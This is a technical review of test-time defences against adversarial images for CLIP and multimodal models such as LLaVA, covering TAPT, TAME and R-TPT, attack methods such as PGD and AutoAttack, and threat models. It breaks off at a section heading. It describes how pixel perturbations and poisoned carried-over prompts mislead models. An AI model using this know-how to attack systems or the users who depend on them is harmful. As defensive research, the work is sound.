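# Adversarial robustness defences for visual question answering and visual reasoning in large multimodal models

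## Adversarial images, CLIP and multimodal models

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice, but it can change the model's answer, for example by making it label a photograph of a cat as something else. Researchers have studied the problem for over a decade, mostly in image classification, where the model picks one label from a fixed list. The best-established defence is to retrain the model on adversarial images, which takes a lot of computation for large models. A test-time defence instead does extra computation on each incoming image, without changing the model's weights.

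*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a defence for CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by finding the text description closest to it. TAPT, short for test-time adversarial prompt tuning, adjusts a small set of trainable vectors for each incoming image. The paper acknowledges that it covers only image recognition, and names visual reasoning and visual question answering, in models such as GPT-4V and Gemini, as a promising direction. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published eighteen months later, extends the method and repeats the sentence about future work with "GPT" in place of "GPT-4V". GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, and the first Gemini, Google's family of models for text and images, both date from 2023. By December 2026 OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's was Gemini 4.

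In 2026 it was still unclear whether a defence built for a classifier also protects a model that gives written answers to questions about an image. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, observe that earlier work on test-time defences for images dealt mainly with CLIP classification. Fu's (2026) survey, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, fits that description, since its experiments compare defences only on classification datasets, nine in all.

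### The perturbation budget, PGD and AutoAttack

CLIP's smaller versions take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers in total, each originally a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the most that an attacker may change any one of these values. Papers give it as a fraction of 255 because models rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255 therefore lets the attacker move every value up or down by one step, and a budget of 8/255 by up to eight. In symbols, the attacked image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε, where x is the original image and ‖·‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any single value.

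A change of one step is invisible. The attacker's advantage lies in choosing the direction of all 150,000 steps together, with the model's own gradients as a guide. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

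Here L is the loss, which grows as the output of the model with weights θ moves away from the correct answer y. Each step, of size α, moves every pixel value in the direction that increases the loss. Π then trims any value that falls outside the budget, which keeps the total change within S, the set of allowed changes. The number in names such as PGD-10 and PGD-100 is the number of steps.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, which proved too optimistic for some defended models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss function, whose gradient shrinks to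 zero when the model is extremely confident. The attack then stalls, making a vulnerable model look robust.

Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, is a stronger standard test. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients and works by querying the model. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and compared the robust accuracy, meaning the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly, with the figures in the original papers. AutoAttack gave a lower figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

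CLIP without a defence loses most of its accuracy even under PGD-10, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. In Fu's comparison, PGD-10 at a budget of 1/255 cut its accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of pet breeds, and from 83.9% to 0.7% on a dataset of dishes. Accuracy under attack was highest on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, at 14.7%. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, CLIP's average accuracy over the eleven datasets in TAPT was 0.1%.

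### How CLIP picks a label

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders together on images and their captions, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) and lowered it for every mismatched pair.

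Nothing in this training mentions class labels. To classify an image, one writes a description for each of K classes, typically with the template "A photo of a {label}.", and computes how close the image vector lies to each description. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(100\,\cos(I(x), T(t_k))\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(100\,\cos(I(x), T(t_j))\right)}$$

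I(x) is the image vector, T(t<sub>k</sub>) is the vector of the k-th description, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. The factor of 100 follows the formula in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). Radford and colleagues learned the scale during training and capped it at 100.

The factor of 100 can make a small lead look like near certainty. If "cat" leads "dog" by 0.03 in cosine similarity, the softmax turns this into odds of about 20 to 1 (e³ ≈ 20). An attacker can make the odds even by shifting the image vector just enough to close that 0.03 gap.

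The wording of the descriptions also affects the result. Using the template instead of the bare class name improved accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard classification dataset, by 1.3%. Since text can change CLIP's decisions without changing its weights, researchers began to tune the text input automatically. This idea led to the defences that TAPT was meant to extend.

### How LLaVA writes an answer

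A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images and replies in free text. The builders of GPT and Gemini keep the internals of their models to themselves, so most research on attacks and defences uses LLaVA, an open model whose design is simple enough to state in one line. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP's image encoder g, the language model Vicuna, and a trainable matrix W to connect them:

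$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

The encoder turns the image X<sub>v</sub> into a grid of vectors Z<sub>v</sub>, one for each patch. The projection matrix W converts these into vectors H<sub>v</sub> of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then takes them as input alongside the user's question, without using CLIP's text encoder.

Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. They kept the image encoder frozen throughout. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor, LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network and uses a version of CLIP that accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. This version divides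 each image into patches 14 pixels wide, so the language model receives 576 image vectors.

*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) points out that freezing the encoder leaves it without any protection against adversarial inputs. LLaVA therefore shares any weakness that makes CLIP's image vectors easy to disturb.

The answer comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole answer X<sub>a</sub> of length L is the product of these:

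$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}, X_{a,<i}\right)$$

An attacker can run PGD almost unchanged on this. In Malik and colleagues' formulation, the loss is the negative logarithm of that product for the correct answer, and the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that maximises it. The gradient runs back from the text through the language model, the projection and the encoder to the pixels. An attacker who wants a particular sentence instead minimises the loss for that sentence. For these targeted attacks, papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that produce the result the attacker wanted.

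| | CLIP classifying an image | LLaVA answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| Text input | K class descriptions, fixed beforehand | A question, often with an instruction about the form of the answer |
| Output | One label out of K | Any sentence |
| Probabilities | One set, over K labels | A new set for every token, over the whole vocabulary |
| What an attacker can aim for | Another label | A wrong answer in any wording, or a sentence of the attacker's choice |

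Free text also makes it harder to tell whether a model has given the same answer twice. In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues asked the model about the colour of a man's shirt and got "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When they added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase", they got "Yellow." Both answers are right, but they have almost no tokens in common. A classifier assigns a single probability to "yellow", whereas LLaVA's probability for the same answer is spread across every acceptable phrasing.

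### Visual question answering and visual reasoning

The question about the shirt is a typical case of visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question in words about an image. Visual reasoning requires several inferences from the image, such as comparing, counting or reading a chart. An example from LLaVA's training data shows people standing around a black car with suitcases and backpacks on the ground, and the question is "What challenges do these people face?" The answer is that they have to fit all of the luggage into the car. No single object in the image shows this, so the model has to identify the bags and the car, infer what the people intend, and recognise that space is short. The two tasks overlap, and many VQA datasets contain questions of both kinds.

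The VQA systems that Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) tested in *Making the V in VQA Matter* were classifiers that chose among the 1,000 or 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data instead of generating free text. Multiple-choice questions still work in much the same way, since the model only has to name the letter of an option. How much a defence for classifiers must be adapted therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the task.

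VQAv2 is one of four VQA datasets that recur in the experiments on defences. Goyal and colleagues built it, with about 1.1 million pairs of an image and a question, because models could score well on the older version without using the image. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", for example, was right 87% of the time. For most questions, they therefore added a second, similar image with a different answer. This only partly fixed the problem, as a model given the question without the image still reached 43% on the new dataset, against 59% for the best system they tried. That figure matters when interpreting robust accuracies on VQAv2, because a model can still score well above zero when an attack only prevents it from using the image. An attack that steers the model towards wrong answers can push accuracy lower.

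TextVQA has 45,336 questions about writing, such as signs and labels, in 28,408 images (*Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, 2019). For *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), Gurari, Li and colleagues collected more than 31,000 spoken questions from blind people about photographs they had taken with their phones. Many of the photographs are of poor quality and some of the questions have no answer, which makes VizWiz the closest of the four datasets to everyday use. OKVQA questions require outside knowledge as well as the image. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model (7 billion parameters) makes many errors even on unaltered images, scoring 78.5% on VQAv2, 58.2% on TextVQA and 50.0% on VizWiz.

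### What the attacker knows and who can defend

A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients, as PGD does in the formula above. Anyone can mount one against LLaVA or CLIP, whose weights are public. Against GPT or Gemini, an outsider has to use a transfer attack, which means computing the adversarial image on an open model and hoping that it also fools the closed one. An adaptive attack optimises the image against the model and its defence together. According to Croce and Hein, stronger or adapted attacks have broken most of the defences proposed in earlier years.

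In these papers, it is easy to miss the difference between a white-box attack, which uses knowledge of the model, and an adaptive attack, which also accounts for the defence. In TAPT's threat model, the attacker knows CLIP's architecture and weights and alters the image before inference starts, but this does not imply knowledge of the tuning that follows. Malik and colleagues state that the attacker in their own tests of test-time defences has the weights and gradients but does not know what the end user will do to the image. They call this setting "black-box", a term Ye and colleagues use for a far weaker attacker who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. The label alone therefore gives little indication of how hard a test was.

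Access to the model also limits the defender. TAPT requires the defender to own the model because it relies on a learned prompt. This literature uses "prompt" for two different things. A written instruction, such as the request for a one-word answer above, is ordinary text that anybody can type. A learned prompt is a set of trainable vectors that the defender adds to the model's input after the image or text has been converted to vectors, and it does not correspond to readable words. Tuning it requires gradients from inside the model, and using it requires a way to insert vectors, which no chat window offers.

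OpenAI or Google could apply a method like TAPT to their own models, and so could anyone who runs an open model such as LLaVA. A user who has only an interface can crop the picture or add noise to it before uploading, reword the instruction, or ask several times and compare the answers. The TAPT paper names OpenAI and Google in its sentence on future work, and only those two companies could carry out that work as written. Outside researchers have to test the idea on open models.

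## Test-time adversarial prompt tuning on image classification

TAPT builds on test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a method for images that have not been tampered with. Shu, Nie and colleagues introduced TPT in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022) to make CLIP more accurate on images that differ from the standard datasets, such as artistic renditions of everyday objects. TPT turns the words "a photo of a" in the class descriptions into trainable vectors and adjusts them for each incoming image. It first makes multiple views of the image (altered copies, such as crops) and computes CLIP's class probabilities for each. It then discards the views with low-confidence predictions and changes the vectors to make CLIP's predictions on the rest more consistent.

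TPT needs neither a label nor a second image. Shu and colleagues did not change CLIP's weights because fine-tuning them tends to make the model worse on unfamiliar data. The method raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points over several datasets of unusual images, and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a standard classifier mislabels.

Shu and colleagues also tried TPT on a small visual reasoning task called Bongard-HOI. Each problem has one set of example pictures in which people perform an action, such as riding a bicycle, and another in which they do something else with the same object. The model has to infer the action and decide whether a new picture shows it. TPT beat the previous best method by 4.1 points, but it used a different loss for this task. It tuned the prompt and two trainable answer labels on the example pictures, using their correct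 labels. An ordinary question about an image comes without labelled examples. Shu and colleagues did not attack the pictures in either task.

### How TAPT processes an image

TAPT keeps TPT's views and its filter for uncertain ones. It adds a starting prompt that already offers some protection, and a second loss that compares the image's internal vectors with stored statistics. Wang and colleagues describe the following procedure for each image:

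1. Start from prompts trained in advance on adversarial ImageNet images.
2. Make 63 random crops and mirror images of the incoming picture, which gives 64 views with the original.
3. Compute the class probabilities for every view and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, or about six views.
4. Average the probabilities of these views and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Compute the mean and variance of the views' vectors in each layer of the image encoder, and measure how far they lie from the stored values.
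6. Take one gradient step that changes the prompts so as to reduce both quantities.
7. Classify the image with the new prompts, then restore the starting prompts for the next image.

The starting prompts come from adversarial prompt tuning (APT), an earlier kind of defence that trains prompts once and then leaves them fixed. It solves

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(I(x', P_v),\, T(y, P_t)\big)$$

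where P<sub>v</sub> and P<sub>t</sub> are the learned prompts in the image encoder I and the text encoder T. The inner maximisation is an attack on each training image x with label y, and the outer minimisation adjusts the prompts to lower the loss on the attacked images. Adversarial training works in the same way, but changes all the weights of the model, whereas APT changes only the prompts. Wang and colleagues trained the starting prompts for 100 epochs, and their attacks for this kind of training used just two PGD steps.

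They tried prompts in the image encoder alone, prompts shared between the two encoders, and separate prompts for each. Separate prompts gave the highest average robust accuracy. That design adds two trainable vectors to each encoder in each of nine layers.

### The entropy loss

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. It is zero when the model puts everything on one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. TAPT takes the entropy loss from TPT:

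$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde{p}_i \log \tilde{p}_i$$

K is the number of classes and p̃<sub>i</sub> is the probability of class i, averaged over the selected views. An example with invented numbers shows how the loss can correct a wrong classification. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and someone has altered a photograph of a cat so that CLIP classifies it as a dog.

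| View | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Crop A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Crop B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Crop C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Average without crop C | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

The highest possible entropy for three classes is about 1.10, so crop C contains almost no information and the filter removes it. "Cat" has the highest average probability across the other three views, so any change to the prompts that strengthens its lead lowers the loss. For instance, moving the average to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08 would reduce the entropy from 0.93 to 0.78. The same prompt change also affects the classification of the whole picture, which may change back to "cat".

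The example works because the attack failed on two of the crops. This can happen because the attacker fitted the pixel changes to the whole picture, and cropping and resizing displace and blur them. But the formula doesn't take into account which class is correct. If the cat and dog columns were swapped, the entropy would still be 0.93, and the gradient step would make CLIP more confident that the cat is a dog. The filter can make this worse because it favours confident views, and an attacked picture often produces a confident wrong answer. Requiring all views to agree is also risky when some of them carry the attack, and *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) drops that part of the loss.

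Even when crops weaken the attack, they can remove details needed for classification. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, a later paper on test-time prompt tuning, criticises methods that use many views because the alterations can destroy the regions that distinguish similar classes. For example, a crop that still shows a bird may have lost the markings that identify its species.

### The alignment loss

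An attack moves the image's vectors away from where they would lie for a clean picture, and the change is visible inside the encoder as well as in its output. TAPT therefore computes the mean and variance of the selected views' vectors in each layer l:

$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{\hat{x} \in H} I_l(\hat{x}, P), \qquad \sigma_l^2 = \frac{1}{|H|-1}\sum_{\hat{x} \in H} \big(I_l(\hat{x}, P) - \mu_l\big)^2$$

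H is the set of selected views and I<sub>l</sub>(x̂, P) is the vector of view x̂ in layer l with the current prompts. Before deployment, the defender computes two sets of reference values on ImageNet. One set uses the adversarially trained prompts and the other uses prompts trained on clean images. CLIP's own training data would be a better reference, but OpenAI has not released it. The distance from the adversarial reference is

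$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \big(d(\mu_l, m_l) + d(\sigma_l^2, s_l)\big)$$

N is the number of layers, m<sub>l</sub> and s<sub>l</sub> are the stored mean and variance for layer l, and d adds up the absolute differences between two vectors. The distance from the clean reference, L<sub>clean</sub>, has the same form. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAPT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$$

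Values of α near 1 favour robustness, and values near 0 favour accuracy on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5.

The match can only be rough, because the loss compares about six versions of one picture with a whole dataset. A photograph of a cat should not have the same average vectors as ImageNet. The loss can still help if the attack shifts the vectors further from the reference than the picture's subject does. One small gradient step will not erase the subject's effect on the vectors.

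### What TAPT achieved

Wang and colleagues tested TAPT on ImageNet and ten smaller datasets covering everyday objects, textures, satellite photographs, pets, aircraft, food, flowers, cars, scenes and human actions. They used two versions of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which divide images into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively. Most results use a perturbation budget of 1/255.

Under AutoAttack, fixed APT prompts averaged 17.2% accuracy with ViT-B/16 and 11.0% with ViT-B/32. TAPT raised these averages by 36.6 and 38.0 percentage points. The designs with shared prompts or with prompts only in the image encoder gained 25.9 to 34.1 points. A single gradient step accounted for most of the improvement. Further steps helped on some datasets, including ImageNet and textures, but not on satellite photographs.

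On unaltered images, TAPT with separate prompts was 10.4 points more accurate on average than fixed APT prompts. Much of this gain was accuracy that APT itself had lost. On the satellite photographs, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 48.3%, which accounts for about three of the 10.4 points. On ImageNet, where the APT prompts had been tuned, it rose only from 63.8% to 65.8%. The comparison does not include CLIP without a defence, so it does not show how much accuracy a user loses by turning TAPT on.

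The restoring of the prompts after every image turned out to be essential. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the changes for longer, so that each image started from the prompts that the previous one had left behind:

| Prompts restored | ImageNet | Average of the ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| After every image | 49.92% | 47.85% |
| After every 8 images | 51.14% | 47.53% |
| After every 32 images | 51.62% | 44.50% |
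| Never | 0.48% | 3.79% |

Carrying the prompts over for a few images helped slightly on ImageNet, the source of the starting prompts and the reference values, but 32 images were already too many on other datasets. Without any reset, the defence collapsed to 0.48% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing among the 1,000 classes would give about 0.1%. A likely reason is that the entropy loss reaches zero if the prompts make CLIP choose the same class with full confidence for every image. Prompts can reach that state over thousands of consecutive steps, but not in a single step. Wang and colleagues also point out that an attacker could poison prompts that carry over by sending images designed to spoil the answers for later users. They recommend resetting the prompts after every image.

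### TAME: several prompts and a router

In the TAME paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a single prompt is too limited a correction, because attacks distort different images in different ways. TAME holds five prompts, which they call experts, and mixes them afresh for each image. A small network called a router reads the image's patch vectors and computes a weight π<sub>e</sub> for each expert. The mixed prompt is the weighted sum:

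$$\tilde{P}(x) = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \pi_e(x)\,P^e, \qquad \pi(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}\big(G_t(x)\big)$$

G<sub>t</sub>(x) contains the router's scores for the E experts at patch vector t. The router averages these scores over all T patch vectors, so every part of the image affects the mixture. With one expert, the formula reduces to an ordinary single prompt. The gradient step at test time updates the experts and the router but leaves CLIP's weights frozen.

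The mixture could fail in two ways. The router might always choose the same expert, or the experts might become copies of one another. TAME adds a penalty for each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big(\bar{\pi}_e - \frac{1}{E}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[\cos(p^i, p^j)\big]_+$$

Here π̄<sub>e</sub> is the average weight of expert e over the selected views. The balance penalty is zero when all five experts have a weight of 0.2 and rises to 0.16 when one expert has all the weight. The diversity penalty grows when two experts point in similar directions, and pairs that point in opposite directions add nothing to it. The rest of the loss is the same as in TAPT, but TAME uses 256 views instead of 64.

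| Average robust accuracy, budget 1/255 | ViT-B/16, PGD-100 | ViT-B/16, AutoAttack | ViT-B/32, PGD-100 | ViT-B/32, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 4.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Fixed APT prompts | 22.7% | 17.2% | 20.8% | 11.0% |
| TAPT | 48.1% | 53.8% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| TAME | 51.6% | 54.1% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

Under AutoAttack, TAME led TAPT by 0.3 points with ViT-B/16 and 0.1 with ViT-B/32. This lead came entirely from ImageNet, where TAME reached 60.8% against TAPT's 55.1% with ViT-B/16. TAPT was slightly ahead on average across the ten other datasets with both versions of CLIP. TAME's advantage was clearer under PGD-100. With ViT-B/16, it led by 11.7 points on ImageNet and by an average of 2.6 points on the other datasets. Since the experts and the reference values both come from ImageNet, some of TAME's gain may come from a better fit to that dataset.

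The extra views do not seem to explain the gain on ImageNet. With a single expert, TAME scored 51.2%, close to TAPT's 49.9%. Three experts raised the score to 60.6% and five to 61.7%, while seven and nine did slightly worse than five. TAME's test-time step had little effect on unaltered images, raising the mixed prompts' average accuracy from 63.0% to 63.4%. When Wang and colleagues never restored the prompts, TAME collapsed, as TAPT had, and scored 0.14% on ImageNet.

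They also tested a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, which has the same patch width as the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. With the mixed prompts, its accuracy under PGD-100 was already 53.8% before any test-time tuning. Tuning raised this to 59.8%, a gain of 6.0 points, compared with 25.9 for ViT-B/16. Most of the larger encoder's robustness came from the prompts trained in advance, so the figures for the smaller encoders may overstate what tuning on each image would add in a multimodal model.

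### Larger budgets and the cost per image

TAME's protection weakens quickly as the allowed pixel changes grow. Its average robust accuracy fell from 51.6% at a budget of 1/255 to 40.6% at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255. Running TAME with four gradient steps instead of one helped most against the strongest attack, raising accuracy at 4/255 to 28.8%. A change of 4/255 is still hard to see, so an attacker has little reason to stay at 1/255.

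An independent test of TAPT produced a similar result. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports results from TAPT's official code on ten datasets other than ImageNet. Under PGD-100 at 4/255, TAPT averaged 12.3% accuracy, ranging from 2.6% on aircraft to 38.7% on everyday objects.

In the same test, TAPT lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two points, a modest loss if it provides real protection. It scored 60.4% on these datasets, compared with 62.7% for the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, without a defence. The main table lists TAPT's score next to 58.9% for undefended CLIP, which makes TAPT appear to improve accuracy. The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* explains that the other figures in the table are for ViT-B/32, and that TAPT ran on ViT-B/16 because its developers had released reference values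 only for that version.

Estimates of computing time differ much more. On an Nvidia A100 processor, Wang and colleagues measured an extra 0.095 seconds per image for TAPT with prompts in the image encoder alone, and about 0.17 seconds for the two designs with prompts in both encoders. For TAME, which handles four times as many views, Wang and colleagues report 0.105 to 0.172 seconds, but on the newer H200. In the independent test, also on an A100, TAPT took 3.57 seconds per image, against 0.06 for CLIP alone, and used 8.87 gigabytes of extra memory per image, against 0.18. The more than twentyfold gap between the A100 timings for TAPT suggests that computing time depends heavily on the implementation. Some of the extra time and memory is inherent to the method, which has to store gradients and tune the prompts for each image separately, so it cannot process many images in one batch.

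### Which loss does the work

Both papers include an ablation on ImageNet, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. Their results are opposite. The TAPT figures come from Wang and colleagues' supplement.

| Robust accuracy on ImageNet | TAPT | TAME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts, no test-time tuning | 21.16% | 25.31% |
| Entropy loss alone | 38.25% | 30.46% |
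| Alignment loss alone | 28.74% | 57.63% |
| Both losses | 48.18% | 61.70% |

The entropy loss alone adds 17 points in TAPT but only five in TAME, while the alignment loss alone adds fewer than eight points in TAPT and 32 in TAME. All of TAME's runs with test-time tuning also used its own penalties for the experts.

The TAME column appears to mix results from two versions of CLIP, which inflates the total gain. Its first figure, 25.31%, matches the result elsewhere in the paper for ViT-B/32 (ViT-B/16 has 28.0%), while its last figure, 61.70%, matches the result for ViT-B/16 (ViT-B/32 has 57.0%). This probably does not change the ranking of the two losses, which are 27 points apart, because the two versions differ by less than five points.

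Wang and colleagues do not explain the reversal. TAME keeps about 25 views where TAPT keeps six, which gives steadier estimates of the means and variances. Its five experts also give the gradient step more ways to move the vectors towards the reference. The experts seem to matter more, because TAME with a single expert and both losses reached only 51.2%, which is lower than its result with five experts and the alignment loss alone. The choice of layers mattered little. Aligning only the last few layers gave 59.3%, and aligning the early and middle ones gave 61.7%.

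The reversal matters for using these methods beyond classification because the entropy loss, unlike the alignment loss, needs a fixed list of classes. TAPT's ablation suggests that dropping the entropy loss would remove most of the benefit, while TAME's suggests that nearly all of it would remain. Neither result is from a multimodal model, and both are for ImageNet, where the reference values fit best.

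### What the attacker knew

A robust accuracy means little without knowing which model the attacker used to compute the images. Wang and colleagues write the attack on TAPT as

$$x' = \underset{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}\big(I(x'),\, T(y)\big)$$

This formula contains no learned prompt P, unlike the formula for training the starting prompts. The attacker therefore finishes the image before TAPT starts tuning, and does not take the tuning into account. The TAME paper has the same formula and description. It is unclear from either paper whether the attacked model was CLIP with handwritten class descriptions, as the formula suggests, or CLIP with the starting prompts already in place.

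The results point the same way. AutoAttack should normally do at least as much damage as PGD-100. It did against fixed APT prompts, cutting accuracy to 17.2%, compared with 22.7% under PGD-100. Against TAPT it did less damage, with accuracy at 53.8% under AutoAttack and 48.1% under PGD-100, and TAME shows the same pattern with both versions of CLIP. A stronger attack can easily do less damage when it targets a different model from the one that gives the final answer, because images that fit the first model very closely may transfer less well to the second.

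The figures of around 50% therefore apply to an attacker who does not anticipate the defence. In a separate test in the TAPT supplement, the attack also targets the alignment loss, and average robust accuracy is 46.3%. That attack still does not go through the whole procedure of views, gradient step and final prediction.

### The limitations that both papers state

Wang and colleagues list the same limitations for TAME as for TAPT. Both methods mainly address attacks on the image, are restricted to image recognition, and need to be faster before industry uses them. Wang and colleagues propose extending the alignment to other kinds of input. Neither paper proposes a version of the entropy loss for open-ended answers, or tests the alignment loss on an image encoder that feeds a language model.

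## Test-time defences against attackers who know them

The robust accuracies of TAPT and TAME come from attacks that do not account for the tuning step. Before asking whether such a defence carries over to question answering, it helps to know how well it protects classification against an attacker who plans for tuning. Wang and colleagues did not fully test this. Two other teams did, on three related defences for CLIP, which lost between 61% and 92% of their robust accuracy.

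### R-TPT and the vote over views

Like TAPT, R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) makes 64 views of each image, selects the confident ones and takes one gradient step on a learned prompt. But it uses no prompts trained in advance and no stored statistics, and it has a different loss and way of reaching the final answer.

Sheng and colleagues start from the entropy of the average prediction, which TPT and TAPT minimise, and split it into two terms:

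$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\Big(H(p^b) + \mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar p)\Big)$$

B is the set of selected views, p<sup>b</sup> contains the class probabilities for view b, and p̄ is their average. H(p<sup>b</sup>) is the entropy of the prediction for view b. The KL divergence measures how far that prediction is from the average, and is zero when all views agree. In the earlier example of the cat that CLIP misclassified as a dog, the average of the three selected views had an entropy of 0.93, of which 0.69 came from the uncertainty of the individual views and 0.24 from their disagreement.

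Reducing the KL term pulls every view towards the average. On an unaltered photograph this changes little, because the confident views already nearly agree. On an attacked photograph, the whole picture often gives a confident wrong prediction that distorts the average, and reducing the KL term then pulls the crops that escaped the attack towards that distorted average. R-TPT therefore drops the KL term and minimises only the entropy of each view. This could still make an attacked view more certain of its wrong label, but Sheng and colleagues argue that such a view already has low entropy, so the less certain crops have the most influence on the update.

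A small change to the prompt can rarely rescue an attacked picture whose vector lies far from the right class. R-TPT therefore takes its final answer from a vote of all the views, and gives each one a weight based on its reliability:

$$r_i = \frac{\cos(f_i, f_{j_1}) + \dots + \cos(f_i, f_{j_K})}{K}$$

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the image vector of view i, and j<sub>1</sub> to j<sub>K</sub> are the K other views with the vectors closest to it. A softmax turns these scores into weights. The attacked original's vector tends to lie apart from those of its crops, and in one ImageNet example its weight was close to zero.

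Most of the protection comes from voting at all. Sheng and colleagues report these averages over eight datasets:

| | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| Entropy step alone | 55.2% | 3.6% |
| Plain vote | 50.6% | 41.3% |
| Plain vote and entropy step | 53.3% | 44.3% |
| Weighted vote | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| R-TPT (weighted vote and entropy step) | 53.7% | 45.8% |

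The plain vote, a simple average of the predictions for all views, accounts for 38.9 of R-TPT's 43.4 points of added robustness. The tuning mainly repairs the harm that voting does on unaltered images. Sheng and colleagues do not report a run that votes and keeps the KL term, so it is unclear how much dropping the term helps. A plain vote needs no access to the model's internals, so a user could approximate it by uploading several crops of a picture and comparing the answers.

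These figures are for the ResNet50 version of CLIP under a seven-step PGD attack. The paper gives the budget as 1.0 without a unit, presumably meaning 1/255. With ViT-B/16, a budget of 4.0 and 100 steps, the plain vote reached 33.7% and R-TPT reached 41.2%, so the additions to the vote helped more against a stronger attack.

The results for one of the eight datasets, photographs of aircraft, appear to contain an error. Accuracy under attack is identical to accuracy on unaltered images for every method, even undefended CLIP (15.7% in both cases), which loses nearly all its accuracy on the other seven datasets. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* reports 0.0% for undefended CLIP on attacked aircraft. For the larger ViT-L/14, it reports the same R-TPT results as Sheng and colleagues on the other seven datasets but 17.2% instead of 31.7% on aircraft, which lowers the average from 51.4%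 to 49.6%. Without aircraft, the ResNet50 averages are 44.8% for the plain vote and 49.9% for R-TPT, so the comparison between them hardly changes.

### Counterattacks on the image

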